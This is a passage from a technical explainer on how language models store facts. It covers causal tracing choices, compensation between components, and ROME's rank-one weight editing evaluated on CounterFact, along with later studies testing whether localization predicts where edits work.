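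Noise could inflate the peak by disrupting the model's normal workings, and Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in a different task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", using attention heads that copy a name to the last position. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the heads attended mainly to "John" instead. Under noise, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the answer after a swap, but only about half recovered it after noise.

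The early site may still be real despite such a small effect, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim otherwise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still leaves the model with a famous European landmark, so a restored state only has to supply which one, though it must also compete with everything that now points to Rome. Noise removes much of the category along with the identity. The smaller peak under swapping could therefore be an accurate measure of a narrower effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever a suitable second subject exists, and noise only where none does.

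### Probability or logit difference

The usual alternative to the rise in probability is the logit difference, which is the difference between the model's pre-softmax scores for the correct word and a chosen wrong one.

The choice between probability and logit difference matters because softmax isn't linear. Suppose the model could only answer "Seattle" or "Rome". If a restored state raises the logit difference in favour of "Seattle" from −4 to −2, the probability of "Seattle" goes from 2% to 12%. If it raises the difference from −1 to 1, the probability goes from 27% to 73%. Both are a gain of 2 in logit difference. Measured by probability, a state therefore looks important mostly when it moves the answer from behind to ahead, and looks minor when it contributes while the answer is still far behind.

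For factual recall, this changes which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layters and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the corruption that Meng and colleagues used, the last subject token scores higher by probability but lower by logit difference, so the claim that recall happens specifically at that token depends partly on the metric. However, the logit difference requires a definite wrong answer, which a noisy prompt doesn't provide. Zhang and Nanda took one from the paired prompt, so the 0.77 compares "Paris" with "Rome", even though nothing in the noisy prompt suggests "Rome".

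Measuring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the task with John and Mary, head 11.10 of GPT-2 small makes the correct name less likely. After a swap, that name has an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a head can lower it by at most 3 points. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, below the detection threshold of 2.7. The head was easy to find by logit difference. The limit is not much higher for the corrupted factual prompts, where the correct answer has a probability of 8.47%. For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda generally advise against probability and prefer the logit difference.

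### One layer or ten

A hidden state in layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers added, whereas one MLP output is a single addition. Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten layers at once, from four below the reported layer to five above it. The MLP peak "around layer 17" therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, and this experiment can't single out any one of them.

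If the layers acted independently, restoring a window of them would have the same effect as restoring each layer separately and adding the results. Zhang and Nanda compared the two in GPT-2 XL, corrupting with noise and measuring probability as in the original work. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring the whole window was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. Across all their combinations of metric and corruption method, the peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum, so the non-linearity of probability doesn't fully explain the gap.

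They offer two other explanations. Several layers may perform a computation that none completes alone, in which case the window reveals a real effect. Or restoring a block of layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, which makes the region look more important than it is in normal operation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. They recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the separate effects are small. The single-layer effects in GPT-2 XL are small, with a weak peak at layer 15.

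### Components that compensate

Restoring a state can show that it is enough to recover an answer. To test whether a component is necessary, researchers remove it from an intact run, usually by replacing its output with one from an unrelated prompt. Later components may make up for the loss, which makes the result harder to interpret.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is removed. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of the company's Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They removed one layer's attention or MLP output at the last token and tracked how much each later layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred word. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they removed attention layer 18, and late MLP modules that normally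 lower the preferred word's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Judging one of those layers by the drop in the final score would therefore underestimate its contribution by a factor of about three.

Compensation also occurs outside factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models from several families read ordinary text, and measured how much later parts of the model made up for the loss. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have supplied the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied a lot between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the loss, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

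Possibly 30% of this repair involves no other component. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the running vector by a measure of the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division magnifies everything that remains, including other heads' support for the same word. Cruder methods of removal make this effect worse. For one head in a small model, replacing its output with zeros shortened the vector on 100% of the tokens where the head mattered most, while replacing it with the head's output from other text did so on about 91%.

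Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They gave four open models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons by degrees, from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value they take on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. The contribution $E$ followed a straight line:

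$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 directions, and negative for 52 of them. A negative slope means that the direction opposes the main neurons. It suppresses the verdict in the intact model and suppresses it less when the main neurons weaken, so on this account damage doesn't activate anything new.

The straight line is well supported within the tested range, since fits to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the two values between them with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 directions are little evidence of how common opposition is elsewhere. The response also flattens beyond $\lambda = -1$, and judging whether a statement is true is a different task from naming a city.

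If similar opposition exists in factual recall, it affects causal tracing too. Restoring a state at "le" would raise the probability of "Seattle", and opposing components would undo part of that increase. The indirect effect would measure only the net change, so a state could carry more of the fact than its score indicates.

### Newer models

Later studies have mostly found the early site again, but they disagree about which modules are responsible. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models, using 100 correctly answered facts for each. GPT and Llama models showed the MLP peak at the last subject token. In Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, the largest effects came from attention in the earliest layers. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it isn't independent evidence. The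 depth explanation that Meng and colleagues gave for GPT-J doesn't fit these results, because the Qwen model in the main comparison has 28 layers, while a Llama model with only 16 showed the MLP pattern.

The freezing test complicates the Qwen result, because the effect barely fell when Choe and colleagues froze the early attention modules in their corrupted state. They conclude that freezing doesn't suppress attention well enough, and report that zeroing module outputs over five layers at a time confirmed the importance of early attention. It's also possible that early attention is enough to recover the fact but that other routes through the model can recover it too. Zeroing is a harsh intervention, so it doesn't clearly show which explanation is right.

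In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that early attention contributed to recall in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but the MLP modules at the last subject token were still the main site. Park and Jo divided each fact's indirect effect by its total effect before averaging, whereas Choe and colleagues averaged raw differences in probability. That difference, or the size of the model, could explain why their results disagree.

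*Too Late to Recall*, a 2025 study of models that accept images, used a gradient-based approximation of patching and found early and late sites in every language model tested. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also showed both sites when the entity appeared in an image instead of the text. Three LLaVA models, which add vision to an existing language model, did not use the early MLP modules for images, although their underlying language models used them for names.

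Diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, and each position can attend to words on both sides. Park and Jo traced two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, using the standard noise and measuring the object's probability at the first masked position. Like Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both had an early MLP site at the last subject token, but their peaks were weaker and more spread out. The difference remained when Park and Jo compared facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

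In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) replaced the subject with the mask symbol, which these models see constantly in training, instead of adding noise. They scored restorations in LLaDA from 0 (the corrupted run) to 1 (the clean run). No single MLP module scored above about 0.03, but the modules in layers 1 to 8 scored 0.78 when restored together. Their separate scores would add up to at most about 0.24, so the joint effect is more than three times the sum, a much larger gap than in GPT-2 XL. Also restoring the attention module of layer 0 raised the score to 0.94.

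Using windows of ten layers, Guo and colleagues saw a second peak at the subject, in layers 18 to 25. They call it an artefact of the windows because no single layer there has a large effect. That reason alone is weak, since individual early MLP modules have equally small effects. Layers 0 to 8 together recover almost the whole answer, which is better evidence for the early layers.

They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. When those tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, the layer kept 84% of its effect, although the standard errors are large, so this figure is rough. In LLaDA, then, the state at the subject already depends on how the question is worded. This can't happen in GPT-2 XL when the relation follows the subject, because its tokens can't attend to later ones.

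## Rewriting a single fact

Causal tracing suggests that the middle MLP modules of GPT-2 XL add a subject's properties to the running vector at the subject's last token. If so, changing the output of one of these modules at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", should change the city the model predicts for the Space Needle. Activation patching makes such a change for a single run, while ROME writes it into the weights so that it applies to every later prompt.

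The code release, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, takes a prompt template such as "{} plays the sport of", a subject ("LeBron James") and a new object ("football"). It needs no training examples, and it keeps a copy of the original weights so that the user can undo the edit. ROME computes a key vector $k_*$ for the subject and a value vector $v_*$ for the new fact, then changes one matrix so that it maps the key to the value. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edit layer 18, which they regard as the centre of the MLP effect in their traces and where their edits generalized best. One edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

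### A matrix as a memory

ROME edits $W_{proj}$ (written $W$ from here on), the matrix that maps the MLP module's internal activations $k$ to its output $m$. In GPT-2 XL, $k$ has 6,400 entries and $m$ has 1,600, so $W$ has about ten million entries.

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, a matrix that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. The simplest way to fill such a memory is to multiply each value by its key and add up the results:

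$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

For example, suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the values (5, 2) and (3, 7). The sum is the matrix [[5, 3], [2, 7]]. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (5, 2), and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (3, 7). Recall is perfect because the keys have length one and are perpendicular, so the unwanted terms cancel. But a matrix with 6,400 columns allows at most 6,400 perpendicular keys. With more keys than that, some must overlap, and the best available matrix is the one that minimizes the total squared error of recall.

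The idea dates back to the early 1970s. Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) stored pairs of vectors by summing their products in one matrix. Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972) proposed a similar memory as a model of real neurons, in which each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. The least-squares version for overlapping keys comes from Kohonen and Ruohonen's *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (1973).

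The evidence that MLP modules in trained transformers behave like memories is much more recent. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each neuron of the module (each entry of $k$) as a separate memory. A neuron's key is its weights in the first matrix, which determine what inputs activate it. Its column in $W$ is its value, which the module adds to the output in proportion to the activation.

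They tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows for one neuron in the top layer.

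The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's column into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared the top word with the word that followed the neuron's top passage. The two matched for almost no neurons in layers 1 to 10, but for up to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The lower layers may represent words differently from the output layer, in which case this test would not detect what their columns store.

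Others had suggested the key-value interpretation earlier. Geva and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Sukhbaatar and others, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to Vaswani and colleagues, who wrote the original transformer paper. Researchers still use it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts.

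ROME departs from Geva's reading by treating the whole vector $k$, with all 6,400 activations, as the key, so a fact may be spread over any number of neurons. Some of Geva's own results favour this. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the word that the layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron.

### The key identifies the subject

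To get the key for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the activations $k$ of layer 18 at the last token, "le". It then averages them:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and each $x_j$ is a random snippet of text that the model generated. The averaging is needed because the state at "le" also depends on the text before the name.

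Meng and colleagues report using 50 snippets in the main text, each 2 to 10 tokens long, but 20 in the appendix, ten of them 5 tokens long and ten 10 tokens long. The choice makes little difference for anyone repeating the method. With the 20 snippets, the edits scored 89.2 out of 100 overall on the group's own benchmark. With 60 snippets the score was again 89.2, and adding ten snippets of 50 tokens raised it only to 89.3. Using no snippets lowered it to 86.1.

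The key contains no information about the relation, because the state at "le" can't depend on later words. Layer 18 receives the same key and returns the same value whether the rest of the prompt is about the Space Needle's city, height or architect. An edit that replaces this value to change the city also replaces everything else the module contributed about the Space Needle.

### The value encodes the new fact

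There is no formula for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris", so ROME searches for one. It leaves all the weights alone, treats the output of layer 18's MLP module at the last subject token as a free vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\Big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\Big)$$

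$P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place of the module's normal output, and $P$ is the normal prediction. The sum gets smaller as the new object $o^*$, "Paris", becomes more probable after the prompt $p$. The random snippets $x_j$ go in front of the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on a particular context.

The other term penalizes changes to what the model takes the subject to be. The prompt $p'$ is "Space Needle is a", which the model might continue with "tower" or "landmark". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over continuations differs from the old one, and is zero if they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ appears only in the appendix, where it is 100.

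The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. If the penalty were zero, a loss of 0.05 would mean the model gives "Paris" an average probability of about 95%, since $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$. The resulting vector is $v_*$.

The penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, with a limit on how far any weight could move, the model started to describe the island as a university campus. The model edited with ROME avoided this and described the island as surrounded by "the stunning Loch Lomond". ROME did less well when used to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. In one sample, the edited model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. A penalty on the continuations of a single short prompt can't protect everything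 a model has learned about a subject. The larger GPT-J seemed to preserve the nature of its subjects better, in this example and in the others the team inspected.

### Writing the pair into the matrix

ROME now needs a new matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and changes as little else as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the memory already holds and the columns of $V$ their values. The problem is to minimize

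$$\|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution.

1. Assume that the existing matrix $W$ is the best unconstrained solution. It then satisfies the standard condition for least squares, $W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$.
2. Add the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, and minimize $\tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\hat W k_* - v_*)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives $\hat W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$.
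3. Subtract the equation in step 1 from the one in step 2. The unknown $V$ drops out. With $C = KK^{\top}$, what remains is $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$.
4. Multiply by $C^{-1}$ from the right. Because $C$ is symmetric, the result is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

5. Put this into the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ and solve for $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

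The change is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a rank-one edit. It can alter all ten million entries of $W$, but 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it.

Step 1 holds automatically if we take $V$ to be the outputs that $W$ currently gives for the keys in $K$, because $W$ then fits them perfectly. On this reading, ROME chooses the matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ while changing the current outputs least. Without this choice of $V$, step 1 looks doubtful, because gradient descent on text produced $W$, and nobody has a list of the keys and values it was supposed to fit.

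The last quantity to estimate is $C$, which measures how often the model uses each direction of key space. Meng and colleagues compute it once per layer from 100,000 activation vectors $k$, which they collect by running the model on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They include every token of these articles, not just names. Summing and averaging over the sample give the same update, because any constant factor in $C$ cancels out.

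A small example shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose that typical text contains the key (1, 0) four times for every time it contains (0, 1), so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should map $k_* = (1, 1)$ to $v_* = (1, 3)$. Then:

- $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25.
- The current output for $k_*$ is (1, 1), so $v_* - Wk_* = (0, 2)$ and $\Lambda = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$.
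- The update is [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]], and the new matrix is [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]].

Ignoring $C$, which means replacing it with the identity, would give the update [[0, 0], [1, 1]] instead.

| Key | Output before | Output after | Shift | Shift if $C$ is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | 1.6 | 1.0 |

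Both versions write the new pair exactly. Using $C$ moves most of the disturbance from the common key to the rare one. With the common key counted four times, the total squared disturbance is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2, compared with 5 without $C$.

The same algebra gives the side effect on any other key $k$:

$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,\big(v_* - W k_*\big)$$

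Every other key receives the same change as the edited one, multiplied by a number that measures how much the two keys overlap. If that number were 0.1 for the Seattle Art Museum, the museum would receive a tenth of the Space Needle's change. The edit is therefore most likely to disturb subjects whose keys resemble the edited one. Averaging over Wikipedia gives these subjects little protection, because landmarks make up a tiny share of all tokens. In the toy example's terms, a similar landmark's key is probably closer to the rare key than to the common one.

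### The same update in image generators

The rank-one update comes from work on image generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a project at MIT with a co-author at Adobe Research, treated one layer of a generator as a linear associative memory and derived the update $W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The keys were the features at one location in an image, and the values were the shapes that the generator draws there. If a user copied a helmet from a rider, pasted it onto a horse, and marked a few more horses' heads, the edited generator would put hats on horses in new images.

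"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" edited image generators whose layers had further nonlinear steps after the matrix, so the formula for $\Lambda$ did not apply. It kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and found $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. In a transformer, the output of $W$ is added directly to the running vector, so ROME can compute $\Lambda$ exactly.

The image experiments also tested whether restricting the direction helps. In a model that generates churches, Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires. Their method changed 92% of the dome pixels, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples changed only 41%. Optimizing the same layer without restricting the direction changed 81%, but it also changed the rest of the image much more (0.29 on a measure of perceived difference, against 0.02 with the restriction). Turning domes into trees was harder, and the restricted method changed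 only 49% of the pixels. The method also removed watermarks. Of 1,000 images from the original generator, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom, and after a rank-one edit none did.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the approach to image classifiers. On the ROME project page, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted the framework of the 2020 paper, whose first author was David Bau. They added the use of causal tracing to choose where to edit, and a way to find a key for a name and a value for a fact in a language model.

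### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, a question-answering dataset used in earlier papers on editing. They took 10,000 records, each with a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. After an edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL answered correctly 99.8% of the time for the fact itself and 88.1% for the paraphrase. MEND, a competing editor discussed below, reached 99.3% on paraphrases after being trained on zsRE's own training data using its developers' procedure.

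On zsRE's unrelated facts, the editors' accuracy ranged only from 23.2% to 24.9%, and the unedited model's was 24.2%. The scores are so close because the unrelated facts are drawn at random. For instance, a record about when the army commissioned a Swiss tank comes with a question about an Australian strike. Even a clumsy edit to the fact about the tank would probably not change the model's answer about the strike. The facts to insert are also true, so the model may already have partly learned them.

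For these reasons, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which contains 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects. Each record asks for a false statement. One of them moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow and comes with

- two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in";
- ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which really is based in Ankara;
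- prompts for longer text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", which test whether the new fact has indirect consequences.

The neighbourhood prompts are the important innovation. Their subjects are chosen to resemble the edited one, because a linear update is most likely to disturb similar subjects.

The three main scores compare the probability of the new, false object $o^*$ with that of the original, true object $o^c$.

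| Score | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the prompt used for the edit |
| Paraphrase (generalization) | $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on a paraphrase |
| Neighbourhood (specificity) | $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$ on a prompt about a similar subject |

Each score is the percentage of successes. The test compares only two words, so an edit can succeed even if the model would answer with a third word. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average difference between the two probabilities.

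The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, this is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0}+\frac{1}{96.4}+\frac{1}{75.4}} \approx 89.2$$

The harmonic mean of an editor's scores is low if any one of them is very low. An editor with scores of 100.0, 97.0 and 5.5 would have an ordinary average of 67.5 but a harmonic mean of about 15.

Two more scores evaluate longer text. The consistency score compares the words in the edited model's text with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. The fluency score measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the model's text, and falls if the text becomes repetitive.

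### ROME and its rivals in 2022

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other editing methods. Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement. In this comparison, it changed only one layer's MLP. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but keeps every weight close to its original value. MEND, by Eric Mitchell and others, trains a separate network that converts the gradient for a new statement into a weight change. Knowledge Neurons, by Damai Dai and others, picks a few neurons that seem responsible for a fact and writes word embeddings into their weights. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records.

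| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

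Nearly every editor could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME also did well on both of the other columns, paraphrases and neighbours. Fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but spoiled most of the neighbours. Constraining the fine-tuning protected the neighbours, but more than half of the paraphrases then failed. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 78.1, so ROME's edits lowered it by 2.7 points.

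Despite ROME's paraphrase score of 96.4, its edits were weaker on paraphrases than on the edited prompt. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. That was still well ahead of plain fine-tuning (46.6) and MEND (12.2).

ROME also performed well on other models of the period. On GPT-J, it scored 91.5 overall on 2,000 records, while the next-best method, constrained fine-tuning, scored 68.7. On two smaller versions of GPT-2, ROME scored 87.4 and 88.2.

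Some of the comparisons are fairer than others. Meng and colleagues tuned the layer for both kinds of fine-tuning on a sample of CounterFact, and they tested a version of MEND trained on CounterFact as well as the standard one. But Dai's group had developed Knowledge Neurons for BERT, and the comparison used another group's adaptation with its default settings. The project page presents ROME's success as confirming that memories are linear and not stored in individual neurons. The poor score of Knowledge Neurons is little evidence for this, because the method also uses a scaled word embedding as its value instead of an optimized vector. The same researchers designed both ROME and the benchmark on which it won, and the results cover only the editors and tests of 2022.

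After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote in a sample text that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine" and had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister. It still wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. When MEND or an older editor of the same type made the change to Curie instead, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

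### Human judges

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from three versions of GPT-2 XL: the original, one edited with ROME and one edited with constrained fine-tuning. They made 150 evaluations covering 50 false facts, ranking the texts for consistency with the new fact and for fluency. They were 1.8 times as likely to rank ROME's text above the fine-tuned model's for consistency, but 1.3 times as likely to rank the fine-tuned model's text higher for fluency.

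If these factors are ratios of votes, ROME won about 64% of the comparisons on consistency and lost about 57% on fluency. With 150 votes, a 64% share is very unlikely to be luck, but chance alone would produce a fluency gap this large roughly one time in ten. The loss of fluency is therefore plausible but not firmly established. The automatic fluency score was practically the same for both editors (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning), so if the loss is real, the score did not reflect it. The volunteers did not see text from plain fine-tuning, which did better on paraphrases than constrained fine-tuning.

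### Limits that Meng and colleagues state

ROME changes one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues describe the method as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, and say they did not intend it as a practical way to train large models.

Even after a successful edit, the model generates plausible consequences that the edit did not specify. The request about Pierre Curie did not mention vaccines; the model produced that detail because it fits a man of medicine. Meng and colleagues warn that such details are likely to be false, so they advise against relying on language models as a source of facts in critical settings. They also point out that anyone who can edit a model directly could use the same method to insert misinformation or bias.

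## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test what causal tracing had suggested, and they took its success as evidence that middle MLP modules store facts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Restoring a middle-layer hidden state at the last subject token brings back the correct answer.
2. The MLP modules in those layers do the recalling.
3. Editing those modules changes the fact better than editing other places does.
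4. Therefore, the model stored the fact in those modules.

The first two premises rely on tracing, whose results depend on the noise, the metric and the window size. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also needs the plausible assumption that an edit works best where the model stores the original fact. An edit could instead override the old fact from somewhere else.

### ROME's sweep over layers and tokens

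The evidence for the third premise is a sweep over layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues repeated their edits at many combinations of the two, each time taking the key from that token at that layer. They measured generalization in three ways and specificity in one. Edits at the last subject token did best, with both generalization and specificity peaking in the middle layers and generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at other tokens failed to carry over to other wordings, disturbed other subjects, or both. When the team edited attention modules in late layers instead, the model only repeated the new statement.

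This matches the traces closely, since the effect of MLP outputs had peaked around layer 17. The sweep is also much better evidence than a single successful edit, because it shows that the same procedure does worse at other layers. However, the sweep and the averaged traces both average over many facts, so they can peak in the same layers even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't help decide where to edit that fact.

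Suppose 60 of 100 facts have their largest tracing effect at layer 6 and the other 40 at layer 18. Suppose also that, in both groups, edits at layer 6 carry over to 95% of paraphrases and edits at layer 18 to 80%. On average, both tracing and editing then favour layer 6. But if edits worked best where the model stored the fact, the other 40 should be easier to edit at layer 18, and they aren't. Researchers can only detect this mismatch by comparing tracing and editing results for each fact.

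### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison at Google and the University of North Carolina. They gave GPT-J prompts from about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token, scaled so that 1 means full recovery of the answer. They then edited the fact with ROME at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers from 1 to 28. The main measure of success was the rewrite score:

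$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

This measure is the increase in the new object's probability after the edit, divided by the largest increase possible. For instance, raising the probability from 2% to 99% gives 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model. Some effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still reached an average rewrite score of 99%. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

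Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to all the edits together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two combined explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because it mostly reflects a failure at one layer that was predictable without tracing. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so nearly all the variation between layers must come from that layer. Given the size of the regression errors, the average there must have been close to zero. Edits fail there because no attention module follows the last MLP module, so a change at "le" can't reach the position where the model predicts the city.

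Most edits were already near the maximum rewrite score, so that score is a weak test of tracing, though this isn't evidence in tracing's favour. Paraphrases give a better test, because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, which left plenty for tracing to explain. Tracing added 2.4 points. For an overall score that averages rewriting, paraphrases and neighbours, tracing added 0.9 points, and its correlation with success was somewhat negative at most layers.

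Hase and colleagues found much the same result with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, with windows of ten layers, and when they used only the effect at the last subject token. They also considered whether most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. To check this, they looked at the 74 of the 652 cases in which the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, and found that tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts.

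Their data also show that the best layer to edit depends on which side effects the researcher counts. As a rough measure of essence drift, they checked how well the edited model still predicted descriptions of the subject that it had written before the edit. Edits to later layers generally scored better on this measure, although edits to earlier layers scored better on most of the others. Including this measure in the overall score moved the best region towards the middle of the model.

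### Four tasks closer to tracing

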